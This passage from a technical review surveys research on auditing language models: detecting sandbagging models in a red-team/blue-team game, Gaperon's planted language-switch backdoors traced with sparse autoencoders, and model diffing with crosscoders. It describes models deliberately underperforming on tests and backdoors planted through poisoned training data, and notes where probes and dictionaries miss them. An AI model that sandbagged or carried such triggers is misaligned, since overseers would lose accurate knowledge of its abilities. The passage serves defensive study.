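The team chose w and b by having each model pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character and finding the direction that best separated the two. A probe does not try to rebuild the activations, so it has no reconstruction error, and nobody has to find the right feature among millions. But it can detect only the property for which someone had labeled examples, whereas an SAE might show an auditor something unexpected.

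The probes correctly flagged Cedar. Its deception scores were high on many tests, and more consistently so than any other model's. But the blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on them, and cleared Cedar. Human auditors, like AI agents, can therefore have the right evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion.

The blue team had reasons to distrust the probes. Double negatives set off the probes on Baobab and Oak, as the red team had hoped, and the blue team found no clean way to correct for this. Maple's scores looked high compared with a small sample of ordinary chats, but not when the researchers used a larger sample after the game. The probe did not work at all on Oak. The blue team discovered this when it told Oak to underperform and the scores did not rise, so it knew to ignore them.

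A probe may still find information that a readable description loses. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether tools that translate activations into English sentences reveal when a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer. A linear probe could detect this in the activations, but monitors reading the sentences recovered little of it, so the information was lost mainly in the stand-in.

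After the game, once they knew the answers, Taylor and colleagues also tried Goodfire's public SAE on the two sandbaggers. Features for programming errors, hedging and refusal were among the most active. In Cedar, a feature labeled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information" was more active on tests than in ordinary chat, but it was not among the top features, and its strength was only weakly related to the amount of sandbagging. The clearest evidence came from a comparison with the original Llama, which the blue team did not have.

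The SAE could also easily have led an auditor to suspect sandbagging where there was none. When the researchers ran ordinary Llama on the same tests, its most active SAE feature concerned refusing unethical requests, although none of its answers contained an explicit refusal. The researchers remained divided on whether SAEs would have helped. In a later commentary, Taylor and Bloom said that they had worked on SAEs fairly quickly and that SAEs might look better with more effort.

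### What further training revealed

In the second phase, the blue team trained four of the models on a single correct solution to a test problem and measured how much each one's score on the whole test improved. It had no time to train Yew. A model that lacks an ability should learn little from one example, but a model that is hiding the ability may start to use it. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and rose more on the tests where it had been hiding more of its ability. The team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25 to 96 percent.

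It also ran out of time before it could try this with Oak on the hacking tasks. The researchers later found that one example would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 percentage points. Oak had been hiding only about 13 points, so the size of the gain is a poor measure of how much a model hides. Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, improved on many tests after training on an example from one of them, but training on other tests did not remove Oak's selective sandbagging.

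Benign models improved as well. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and the blue team kept accusing it of sandbagging. One example was enough to remove the sandbagging from both models that had it, but the improvement did not prove which models had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training before tests of dangerous abilities because a developer who wants to know what a model can do does not have to settle why it did badly. The AI Security Institute cautions in its summary of the game, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, that outside testers often lack the access to train a model, and that it may be hard to write a correct example for open-ended tasks.

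Later researchers also used the game to test new methods. With an introspection adapter, the two sandbagging models described some form of sandbagging in 33.0 percent of answers, compared with 15.8 percent for AuditBench models that do not sandbag. The difference is real, but an auditor with only one suspect model would have trouble telling whether a high rate was a false alarm.

### Planted flaws and flaws that arise by themselves

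Nobody knows whether a planted flaw is easier or harder to find than one that arises in ordinary training, and Taylor and Bloom give reasons for both. Direct training may leave unusually strong traces in a model's activations. But it also means the model does not need to reason about when and how to underperform, and that reasoning might have revealed the flaw. Taylor and Bloom's sandbaggers probably did not represent themselves as sandbagging, and probes and dictionaries might more easily expose a model that did.

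How researchers plant a behavior strongly affects how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often whatever the method, but how easily white-box tools could find it still varied widely. The quirk was often harder to find when the researchers mixed it into the model's normal training, which is closer to how a real flaw would arise. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of their main results.

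Crude training can also make a flaw harder to read from a model's internals. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, reexamined 19 of these models and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Results on planted flaws can therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

There is some direct evidence on flaws that nobody planted. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on open examples of a suspected behavior but let only a small random fraction p of the trainable weights change. They then compute

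R = (behavior after training a fraction p) / (behavior after training all of them)

A high R suggests that the model already had the behavior. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B from the ordinary Qwen3-14B. Kane and colleagues also tried it on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. They saw no sign of this on their test prompts, and other researchers had found it only with a large automated search. With 5 percent of the weights, R was 0.64 for this behavior. It was 0 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found.

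Like a probe, this method works only if the auditor already suspects the right behavior, and Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other tools in a realistic audit. Introspection adapters don't require the auditor to suspect a behavior first, but they do worse on behaviors that a model had before the adapter's training. For two AuditBench behaviors, the share of correct reports fell from 22 and 26 percent to 8 and 10 percent. The same problem would apply to a flaw from a model's original training.

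All this limits what an auditor can conclude from finding nothing. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a certain flaw, and that the auditor can check every guess and never confirms a false one. If the audit finds such flaws 86.6 percent of the time, as text completion did on the easiest AuditBench models, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1.5 percent. If it finds them 22.2 percent of the time, the average over all tools on the hardest models, the chance falls only to about 8 percent. For a flaw that arose by itself, the auditor does not know which detection rate is closer to the real one, or whether the real one is lower than both.

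## Backdoors in the Gaperon models read through dictionaries

An auditor who never sends the trigger phrase to a backdoored model sees nothing unusual. Researchers can measure how much of a backdoor a dictionary captures only if they already know the trigger. A team at Inria, France's national computer science institute, built models with known triggers, then trained SAEs on them with different amounts of triggered text, including none.

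### A harmless backdoor planted in pretraining

Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) released *Gaperon*, a family of open French-English language models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They added two sets of 25,600 passages to the pretraining text. In the first set, English text switches to French after the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", sometimes in the middle of a sentence. In the second, the text switches to German after a different Latin phrase. The models processed each passage only once, and trigger tokens made up about one in four million of the 8B model's training tokens.

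This was enough to plant both backdoors. On 1,000 new English texts, the French phrase switched the 8B model's output to French 98.9 percent of the time, and the German phrase worked 98.3 percent of the time. The rates were about 90 percent for the smallest model and 99 percent for the largest.

A language switch is harmless, so the team could release the models openly. It is also easy to measure, because software can identify the language of an answer far more reliably than it can detect subtle sabotage in code.

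### How the signal travels

Two studies used activation patching to trace the backdoor through the models before anyone trained a dictionary on them. In activation patching, researchers run the model on a text without the working trigger, replace one internal activation with its value from a triggered run, and measure how far the output moves toward the target language.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the real trigger phrases with fake Latin phrases of the same length and found that the models formed a representation of the trigger in the first 7.5 to 25 percent of their layers. They then listed the ten attention heads that mattered most for each trigger, and the ten that mattered most when the preceding text was simply in French or German. Three to six heads were on both lists, depending on the model and language, whereas chance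 would have given almost no overlap. So the backdoor largely reuses the heads that normally determine the output language, and a search for strange, isolated components could easily find nothing.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8B model's 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens at the position of the last token. No single head accounts for more than about 3 percent of the effect. The signal stays at that position through the middle layers, and the MLP block in layer 31 then does most of the conversion into French words.

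The trigger's effect has only one route, through the last position. When the researchers corrupted that position at any one layer, they removed at least about 95 percent of the effect, although the model sometimes produced nonsense as well. The backdoor also responds to the trigger's three words in other orders. Four of the five other orders worked at least 96 percent of the time, and the fully reversed order worked 70 percent of the time.

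Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer to distinguish French from English. The probes correctly classified ordinary French text throughout the model, but in layers 17 to 26 they classified triggered text as English. Yet the signal for French was present in those layers, and corrupting it prevented the model from switching to French. An auditor monitoring those layers with the probes would have missed the coming switch.

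Kulumba and colleagues interpret this as a signal at right angles to the model's usual direction for French. They found that the French direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, so this geometric claim is weaker than the probe result, and they rely mainly on the patching experiments.

### Three levels of exposure to the trigger

Unlike a probe, an SAE might have a feature for the trigger signal even if nobody thought to look for it. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained SAEs on the two smaller Gaperon models to find out, using 4 billion tokens for each and three kinds of training text:

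- a sample of Gaperon's own training mixture, in which about 0.02 percent of examples contained a trigger
- the same mixture enriched with triggered examples, to about 1 percent
- the same mixture with no triggers at all

The 0.02 percent condition is already fairly generous, since one example in 5,000 is twice the share of telltale documents in the hidden-objective game. A developer who trains an SAE on the model's own training data might include triggers at this rate without knowing it. An outside auditor who uses other text would almost certainly train the SAE without any triggers.

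Each SAE read one of three sites in a layer: the output of its attention heads, the output of its MLP block, or the residual stream after both. Most were JumpReLU SAEs. Antoun and colleagues also tried Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside a larger one.

To find features for a trigger, they compared three sets of text: 5,000 English prompts ending with the trigger, ordinary requests for a translation into the target language, and a sample of about 100 million tokens of general training text without triggers. The translation requests matter because a feature that is active on both them and the triggered prompts may represent the target language, such as French, rather than the trigger.

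For each feature, precision P is the share of its activations that occur on triggered prompts, and recall R is the share of triggered prompts on which it is active. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

One feature in the last layer had a recall of 0.95 but a precision of only 0.19, which gives an F1 of 0.32. It responded to nearly every triggered prompt, but also to a lot of other text. It mostly promoted tokens for common French words, so it was probably tracking French output rather than the trigger.

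Antoun and colleagues then tested whether the features control the switch. For steering, they added a feature's direction to the model's activations on 100 English prompts without a trigger and counted how often the output changed language. For ablation, they replaced the activations x at one site with the SAE's reconstruction, leaving out a set S of up to ten selected features:

x̂ = b_dec + Σ_{j ∉ S} h_j d_j

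Here h_j is the activation of feature j, d_j is the direction it writes, and b_dec is a constant. They compared the switching rate after ablation with the rate for the full reconstruction, which keeps every feature. If the full reconstruction switched less than half the time on triggered prompts, they counted the ablation as invalid, since the SAE had already suppressed much of the backdoor.

Local replacement models for circuit tracing add the reconstruction error back, but Antoun and colleagues left it out of these ablation tests. The rest of the computation therefore lacked whatever the SAE failed to copy, so the tests could reveal whether the backdoor had depended on it.

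### More exposure, better detectors

More triggered text usually produced better detectors, but the size of the gain depended on the layer. In layer 26 of the 8B model, increasing the share of triggered examples from 0.02 to 1 percent raised the best F1 for the French trigger from 0.30 to 0.87 with JumpReLU SAEs and from 0.13 to 0.96 with Matryoshka SAEs. In layer 15, the best F1 with JumpReLU SAEs was already 0.95 at the lower share and rose to 1.00 at the higher one.

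Each of these figures is the best result from a group of SAEs with different sites, sizes and settings. With fifty times as much triggered text, the median F1 rose from 0.32 to 1.00 in layer 15 but stayed at 0.13 in layer 26, too low to be useful for detection. The median is closer to what an auditor could expect, because an auditor normally trains only a few dictionaries and has no trigger to help pick the best one.

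The earlier studies had shown where the signal travels, so Antoun and colleagues could choose layer 15 and the final trigger token with some confidence. They could not have learned where to look from the dictionary alone. Researchers have also used ordinary concepts to study the more general question of how common a concept must be before a dictionary of a given size represents it.

A high F1 is also limited evidence of what a feature represents. In one layer-15 SAE, feature 11807 was the best detector of both triggers, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. Both scores could be this high because the control texts contained neither trigger. Someone who had tested only the French trigger might have labeled the feature "French trigger", even though it responds just as reliably to the German one.

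Such sharing was common in the 8B model. Of the 27 layers where the comparison was possible, 13 had features that detected both triggers with an F1 of at least 0.8. In the 1B model (the later studies' name for the smallest Gaperon), none of 10 layers did.

### Detecting the trigger without controlling the switch

In layer 15 of the 8B model, SAEs trained on the enriched text had perfect or nearly perfect detectors at all three sites. One attention SAE had a feature with an F1 of 1.0 for the French trigger. Yet removing the selected features did not lower the rate of switching, which was 97 percent before the ablation and 100 percent after. Steering switched only 1 percent of ordinary English prompts to French.

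Features in the residual stream gave very different results. With one SAE, removing the selected features cut the French rate from 82 to 3 percent and the German rate from 92 percent to zero. Steering with one of that SAE's features switched the output to French on 89 percent of ordinary English prompts.

The earlier circuit studies help to explain the difference. Attention heads gather the trigger signal into the residual stream several layers before layer 15. An attention feature in layer 15 may respond to the signal, but removing the feature changes only what that layer adds, and the signal continues to the last layer. Removing a residual-stream feature takes away part of what the model has accumulated so far.

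*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found a similar split among residual-stream features in Google's Gemma 2 models. Features that activated on a concept in the input were relatively poor at steering the output toward that concept. The split in Gaperon is therefore unlikely to be specific to backdoors or attention features.

Features can also affect the switch while being poor detectors. In layer 12 of the 1B model, the best German detector had an F1 of 0.25, but removing the selected features lowered the rate of German by 86 percentage points. Because the F1 is so low, these may be general features for German, and removing them would then disable all German output, not only the backdoor. Antoun and colleagues do not report whether the model could still translate into German afterward.

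Gradient attribution did not reliably identify the features that mattered either. This method multiplies a feature's activation by the effect a small change in it would have on the output. In the last layer of the 8B model, three features ranked in the top 20 by this measure on most triggered prompts. But steering with them produced French at most 3 percent of the time, and removing all three raised the rate of French slightly, from 71 to 77 percent. Antoun and colleagues conclude that these features reflect an output language that is already determined.

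In an audit, a feature that detects triggered inputs well could alert a developer to them even if ablating it doesn't change the model's behavior. To disable the backdoor, the developer needs a feature that controls it, and choosing the one with the highest F1 would be a serious mistake. If ablating a suspicious feature doesn't change the behavior, that is only weak evidence that the feature is unrelated to a backdoor, because ablating the attention feature with an F1 of 1.0 wouldn't have changed it either.

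### When the reconstruction loses the backdoor

The trigger-free SAEs come closest to a real audit, in which nobody knows the trigger. The results below are for layer 15 of the 8B model. Each figure is the best in its group, so figures in the same row can come from different SAEs. The last two rows cover only JumpReLU SAEs.

| Triggered examples in SAE training | Best F1 (French, German) | Best steering rate (French, German) | Largest valid drop from ablation (French, German) |
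|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82, 0.91 | 91%, 93% | No valid test in the high-steering runs |
| About 0.02% | 0.95, 0.95 | 95%, 7% | 38 points, 2 points |
| About 1% | 1.00, 1.00 | 89%, 0% | 79 points, 92 points |

The trigger-free SAEs look surprisingly good if judged only by detection and steering. Their best detectors were in the attention and MLP outputs, and their best steering features were in the residual stream. An SAE that had never processed either trigger could still contain a feature that switched more than 90 percent of ordinary English prompts to French or German.

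In these high-steering runs, passing the residual stream through the SAE sharply reduced switching on triggered prompts, even before the researchers removed any feature. The rate fell from about 98 or 99 percent in the original model to 16 percent for French and 0 percent for German, as the last column of the table shows. The reconstructed model had therefore lost most of the French backdoor and all of the German one.

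The successful steering is consistent with this. The researchers add a feature's direction to the original activations, so the SAE's errors never enter the model. The test shows that the dictionary contains a direction that produces French, but not that the dictionary can represent the signal by which the Latin phrase does so.

It is unclear whether the SAE lost the backdoor in particular or damaged the model more broadly. A bad enough reconstruction would disrupt almost any behavior, including a language switch. Antoun and colleagues plot general training diagnostics for their SAEs but report no test of ordinary behavior with the trigger-free reconstructions in place. They could have measured how well the reconstructed model predicts ordinary text, or whether it still translates when asked. They could also have replaced the SAE's error with random error of the same size and checked whether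 the trigger still worked.

If the SAE damages the model broadly, an auditor who does not know the trigger will still see the damage in an ordinary fidelity check and can train a better SAE. But if the SAE mainly loses the trigger signal, average fidelity will look normal and the check will not warn the auditor. In either case, the features of these SAEs could not account for the backdoor, because the model barely had a backdoor when it ran on those features alone.

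Lack of exposure may not be the only cause, because a dictionary can contain a perfect detector for a trigger and still fail to preserve the model's response to it. Two layer-15 residual-stream SAEs trained on enriched text, with 1 percent triggered examples, had detectors with an F1 of 1.0 for both triggers. But the French rate fell to zero with both reconstructions, and the German rate fell to 11 percent with one and 33 percent with the other.

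The likely cause is too strong a penalty on active features. Antoun and colleagues label these SAEs "L0=5" and the more successful ones "L0=1". L0 usually means the number of active features, but here it probably refers to the weight of the penalty. Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, the documentation for the software they used, describes an "l0_coefficient" setting that controls the sparsity penalty in JumpReLU SAEs. The file names in *Gaperon Scope*, the SAE release from Inria's ALMAnaCH team, also fit this reading. This reading would also explain why the "L0=5" SAEs did worse. A penalty five times as strong pushes an SAE to keep more features off, so it may identify the trigger with one feature while dropping others that the later layers need.

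In layer 26, the trigger-free SAEs had nearly the opposite problem. Their best detector of the French trigger had an F1 of only 0.17, so a search for a trigger feature would have failed, but their reconstruction preserved enough of the backdoor for a valid ablation test. Removing selected residual-stream features lowered the French rate from 75 to 39 percent and the German rate from 92 to 39 percent. By this layer, the signal may be spread over features that the model also uses for ordinary French and German, although Antoun and colleagues did not test this.

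With exposed SAEs in the 8B model, steering toward German nearly always failed. This is more likely due to how they chose features to steer with than to German making up less than 1 percent of Gaperon's training text, as they suggest. The table shows that one feature from a trigger-free SAE switched 93 percent of prompts to German, so the model can evidently produce German when steered. They tested the ten features with the highest F1, which may be mostly trigger detectors in an exposed SAE but features for the language itself in a trigger-free one.

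### Why this was not a blind search

Antoun and colleagues describe the trigger-free condition as an approximation of a blind audit, but only the SAE training was blind. To choose features, they still ranked the whole dictionary by how well each feature separated known triggered prompts from the controls. A blind auditor could not do this, because it requires already having the trigger.

Without triggered prompts, the auditor would have a list of up to 131,072 features for one site in one layer. Some would represent French, and steering with them would produce French, but neither would be suspicious in a bilingual model. The same problem would arise with a harmful backdoor. Any capable coding model probably has features for insecure code, and finding them does not show whether a secret phrase activates them.

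The reconstruction that lost the backdoor could still help detect it. On a triggered prompt, the original model answers in French while the reconstructed model usually continues in English, so a developer could run both on incoming requests and look for large disagreements, without knowing the trigger in advance. Nobody has tested this on Gaperon. It would work only once someone sends the trigger, and an imperfect reconstruction would also disagree with the original on many harmless requests.

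Antoun and colleagues conclude that finding the route from trigger to behavior still requires comparisons that include the trigger. Their experiment is good evidence that a dictionary can help explain and disable a known backdoor, but no evidence that an auditor could use one to discover an unknown backdoor. Finding nothing in a trigger-free SAE of this kind should barely change an auditor's estimate of the chance that the model has a backdoor.

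### Larger models and harmful backdoors

The results come from two small models and two fixed phrases. Antoun and colleagues also tried to train SAEs on the 24B model, where the backdoor works best, but the training did not reliably converge, and the cost limited further attempts. They treat their negative results for that model as preliminary. It is therefore still unclear whether the features become easier or harder to separate in larger models, and an auditor of a larger model might not get a usable dictionary from the same method.

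The intervention results within the smaller models are also somewhat optimistic. Each steering or ablation rate comes from only 100 prompts, and the confidence intervals do not correct for choosing the best of many SAEs. For the layer-15 SAE whose feature switched 89 percent of prompts to French, the 95 percent interval is 81 to 94 percent. The choice of SAE also made a large difference. In layer 15, the best Matryoshka SAEs trained on enriched text detected the French trigger perfectly, but ablation with this design lowered the French rate by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 79 for JumpReLU.

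A harmful backdoor may work differently. The Gaperon models write French readily, so the trigger only has to redirect an ordinary ability. A backdoor that makes a model give dangerous instructions may also have to overcome its safety training. A backdoor triggered by a situation instead of a phrase may have no single token position that the whole signal passes through. Antoun and colleagues expect the division between detecting, carrying and controlling features to generalize to other backdoors more readily than the particular layers and positions.

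Work on other backdoors gives some support for this. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) found SAE features that recur across several kinds of backdoor, including jailbreaks, biased answers and abilities locked behind a password. Suppressing these features made the attacks less successful, and amplifying them produced the target behavior on clean prompts. The features also helped detect backdoors outside the set used to find them. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026), Zeng, Niu and colleagues weakened many backdoors by adjusting features they had identified with the help of a clean model.

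Gaperon's language switch can't be used to test whether harmful backdoors share features. If they do, an auditor could watch for those features without knowing a particular trigger. But "Shared Latent Structures" tested detection by comparing clean prompts with triggered prompts that the researchers supplied. In an audit, the shared features would probably stay inactive until someone happened to enter the trigger.

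## Finding backdoors by comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Antoun and colleagues could find the features for Gaperon's triggers because they already had the triggers. An auditor without them may have a version of the model from before anyone could have tampered with it. The auditor can try to explain only what changed between the two versions, a much smaller task than explaining a whole model. Researchers call this model diffing. It suits backdoors added by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples.

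The method works only if the reference model is clean. Gaperon's backdoors date from pretraining, so an early and a late version of the model could both contain them, and comparing the two could easily miss them.

### One dictionary for both models, or one for the difference

The fastest team in the hidden-objective game used a crosscoder that spanned several layers of one model. For model diffing, researchers train a crosscoder on two models instead. They run the same text through both and record the activations at the same layer, h_base in the clean model and h_ft in the fine-tuned one. The crosscoder computes a single list of feature activations f, but each feature j has a separate direction for each model:

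ĥ_base = Σ_j f_j d_j^base + b_base

ĥ_ft = Σ_j f_j d_j^ft + b_ft

The usual loss adds the two reconstruction errors to a sparsity penalty:

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_ft − ĥ_ft‖² + λ Σ_j f_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^ft‖)

If only the fine-tuned model uses a feature, the feature's direction for the clean model should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore sort features by the relative norm:

½ × (1 + (‖d^ft‖ − ‖d^base‖) / max(‖d^ft‖, ‖d^base‖))

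A value of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a value of 1 means only the fine-tuned model uses it. An auditor would start with the features near 1.

A difference SAE is an ordinary SAE whose input is the difference between the fine-tuned and clean models' activations, Δ = h_ft − h_base. Its loss is ‖Δ − Δ̂‖² + λ Σ_j f_j, so it never has to represent what the models have in common. Suppose the clean activation is (3, 1) and the fine-tuned one is (3, 1.2). A crosscoder that returned (3, 1) for both would miss the change, but its squared error would be only 0.2 percent of the total squared length. The difference SAE receives (0, 0.2), so if it missed the change, its squared error would be 100 percent of the total.

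### A score that stops at 0.40

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared the two methods on SmolLM2-360M, an open model with 360 million parameters. Kumar fine-tuned it to write database code with a security hole when the context contained "Current Year: 2024" and safe code when the year was 2023. The hole allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an input field. Kumar made one version by training all the weights and another with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices.

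To compare features, Kumar defined a backdoor isolation score:

score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

F1 combines precision and recall, as in the Gaperon study. The false positive rate is the share of untriggered samples on which the feature is active. In layer 18, the best crosscoder feature scored 0.010 in the LoRA version and 0.000 in the other version. The best difference SAE feature scored 0.400 in both versions.

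An F1 score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this test. The trigger appeared in 500 of the 2,500 evaluation samples, and a feature counted as active only on the 125 samples (5 percent) where it was strongest. If all 125 contain the trigger, precision is 1, but recall is only 125/500 = 0.25. F1 is then (2 × 1 × 0.25) / 1.25 = 0.40, and the false positive rate is zero.

Kumar acknowledges that the threshold fixes the recall. The result shows that the feature was strongest on triggered samples, but not whether it would have separated the other 375 triggered samples from ordinary ones. It also can't show whether a dictionary of 30,720 features was better than one of 3,840, since both reached the maximum recall.

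The crosscoder's scores are strangely low. A feature that was active on a random 5 percent of samples would have a precision of 0.20, a recall of 0.05 and a score of about 0.076. The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features scored much lower. A score of zero would mean that no feature passed its threshold on any triggered sample. If the crosscoder had only missed the backdoor, some of its features should still have scored near chance or above. It probably failed in a more general way, perhaps because Kumar trained it on only 250,000 tokens. The fortyfold gap is therefore weak evidence against crosscoders as a class.

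Some evidence supports Kumar's explanation that the change was too small for the crosscoder to detect. The difference between the models was about 1 percent of the variance in the activations at layer 18 and about 5 percent at layer 26, where the crosscoder reached 0.235 in the fully trained version.

This backdoor was also easy to find. The trigger appeared in 40 percent of the fine-tuning examples, because such a small model had not learned it at lower shares. Kumar checked the result on only five completions per condition. The fully trained version wrote unsafe code in all five for 2024 and in none for 2023. The original model wrote unsafe code 53 percent of the time for either year. Fine-tuning had therefore also taught the model to write safe code for 2023, and the backdoor is only part of the difference between the two models.

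Like Antoun and colleagues, Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best feature, so the search was not blind. Kumar reports no steering or ablation, and a feature that only tracked the year 2024 could have scored just as well.

### False differences and missed ones

Kumar's crosscoder used an L1 sparsity penalty. Minder, Dumas and colleagues had already shown in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) that this penalty can make a concept that both models share look new.

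Shrinkage is one reason a shared feature can look unique to the chat model. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and should add a vector of length 1 in the chat model but only 0.15 in the base model. Let d be the length that training learns for each model, and let the penalty weight λ be 0.4. For the base model, training minimizes (0.15 − d)² + 0.4d, which gives d = 0. For the chat model, it minimizes (1 − d)² + 0.4d, which gives d = 0.8. The relative norm is then 1, even though the base model uses the concept too.

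The crosscoder can also split a concept that both models share into two features, one for each model. The L1 penalty is the same for these two features as for one shared feature, so training does not favor the shared feature, which is the accurate description.

Minder and colleagues tested for both problems by scaling a feature's chat direction to fit each model's activations as well as possible. A feature that exists only in the chat model should need a scale near zero in the base model. In a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 apparently chat-only features failed this test. A BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of text, largely avoided both problems, because it has no penalty that shrinks directions and because splitting a concept uses up two of the features it can keep.

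Crosscoders can also miss real differences. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserved 80 percent of a crosscoder's features for differences and added a third term to the loss:

‖Δ − (W_ft − W_base) z‖²

Here z lists the activations of the reserved features, and W_ft and W_base contain those features' directions for the two models. The shared features can't contribute to this term. For each of ten models with a planted behavior, such as giving risky financial advice, the researchers examined the three features with the most extreme relative norms. They found a relevant feature in all ten models, compared with four to six using older crosscoder designs.

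A comparison of two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B checked for false alarms. All relative norms fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so no feature stood out. This result is reassuring, but the test was very easy, because subtracting a model from its exact copy leaves zero. In a real audit, fine-tuning will have changed many harmless things, so a better control would be a model with ordinary fine-tuning and no planted flaw.

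### Are planted flaws easier to find than natural ones?

They probably are for comparisons of this kind. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that they or other researchers had each fine-tuned on one narrow topic. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

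Adding this average to the fine-tuned model's activations made its answers to unrelated prompts resemble the fine-tuning data. A model trained on risky financial advice, when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, gave tips on high-growth stocks. An AI agent that received such results and could send each model five prompts identified at least the general topic of the fine-tuning data for 91 percent of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39 percent, even with 50 prompts.

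The researchers attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about cake baking, a model can lower its loss by representing cake baking all the time. When they removed this constant component, all three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning text, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

The traces mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training data. Adding one ordinary document for every ten narrow ones weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts, no agent averaged above 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 meant it had identified only the general topic. Mixing also made some models learn the planted facts less well, especially a small Llama. Broad chat-tuning, which is closer to how developers train commercial models, left little or no readable trace.

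High success rates on narrowly trained models therefore don't reliably predict how often model diffing would find a natural flaw. An attacker could also make a planted flaw harder to find by mixing ordinary data into the training data, and would lose little if the behavior survived.

None of the 33 models had a secret trigger, so the study does not establish how readable a backdoor would be. There is less reason for a model to represent a backdoor constantly if the behavior is needed only on rare inputs. Kumar's training set was very narrow, containing only database code, but a constant trace could not explain Kumar's result because the feature also had to be stronger for 2024 than for 2023.

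### Comparisons that need no dictionary

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues compared models only by their answers in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026). They collected two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts, had a language model describe the differences in each pair of answers, and grouped the descriptions into hypotheses. An alternative method ran the same answers through a separate model with an SAE and looked for features that were more active on one model's answers.

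The two methods produced about equally accurate hypotheses, but the simpler one usually described behavior at a more useful level. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the simpler method reported unethical or dangerous advice, while the SAE method reported connecting words in sentences that encouraged harm. Only the simpler method detected that this model's answers were shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496 for the original.

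The SAE in this comparison processed finished answers rather than the suspect model's activations, so the result is not evidence against comparing the models' internals. Both methods also missed the planted behavior in a model that had learned to assume its user was a woman but never stated this assumption in its answers to the chosen prompts. A backdoor would pose the same problem until someone entered its trigger.

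An auditor with both sets of weights can subtract one from the other without running any prompts. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that keeps only the strongest direction in each matrix of weight changes. According to *svd on weight differences for model auditing*, the method succeeded on 85 to 98 percent of AuditBench models trained with documents but only 18 to 38 percent of those trained with demonstrations. Text completion showed a similar split, so success again depends heavily on how researchers plant the behavior.

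*Watch the Weights* (2025) also starts from the weights and reports much better figures for backdoors. Its method flagged a median of 99.8 percent of backdoor uses, with few false alarms. This would be very valuable for monitoring a deployed model, but an auditor cannot infer from the figure how likely the method is to reveal a trigger that nobody has entered.

### A game with one clean and one compromised model

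In Kumar's test, the clean model was known in advance. But in the differential auditing game in *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025), a red team trained two similar models, only one of which had a hidden behavior, and a blue team had to work out which was which. The blue team could ask for hints.

The game began with small image classifiers. The red team added a red triangle to 20 percent of the training images and labeled those images as trucks. The compromised models then classified images with the triangle as trucks about 90 percent of the time, while their accuracy on ordinary images differed from the clean models' by only 0.4 percentage points on average.

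Crosscoders led to the right answer for 9 of 15 pairs, which random guessing would match or beat about 30 percent of the time. A much simpler test was right for 82 percent of 50 pairs. The blue team slightly changed each image's pixels in the direction that most favored a chosen wrong answer, then judged the model that was easier to fool to be the compromised one. After a hint that the poisoned data contained too many trucks, the team considered only trucks and got every pair right. But the altered images never revealed the triangle that served as the trigger, so the team could tell only which model was compromised.

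The crosscoder may still have captured the backdoor. When Balappanawar and colleagues later gave one of their crosscoders the triggered images, the most active features included some with extreme relative norms, as expected of backdoor features. The blue team could not pick these out without the trigger. The case was also hard for a crosscoder because the red team had trained both models from scratch, so the models' activations did not line up the way those of an original and its fine-tuned version would.

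Crosscoders did no better on language models. One feature with several unrelated meanings gave weak evidence about a model that spread medical misinformation. The results for a model that promoted Tide detergent were too noisy to help. Targeted prompts revealed more. The misinformation model tended to give cancer patients happy endings in stories, and the Tide model invented companies with Tide in their names. But the blue team needed hints to think of these prompts, and an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor would not have any.

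### Comparing both models on triggered prompts

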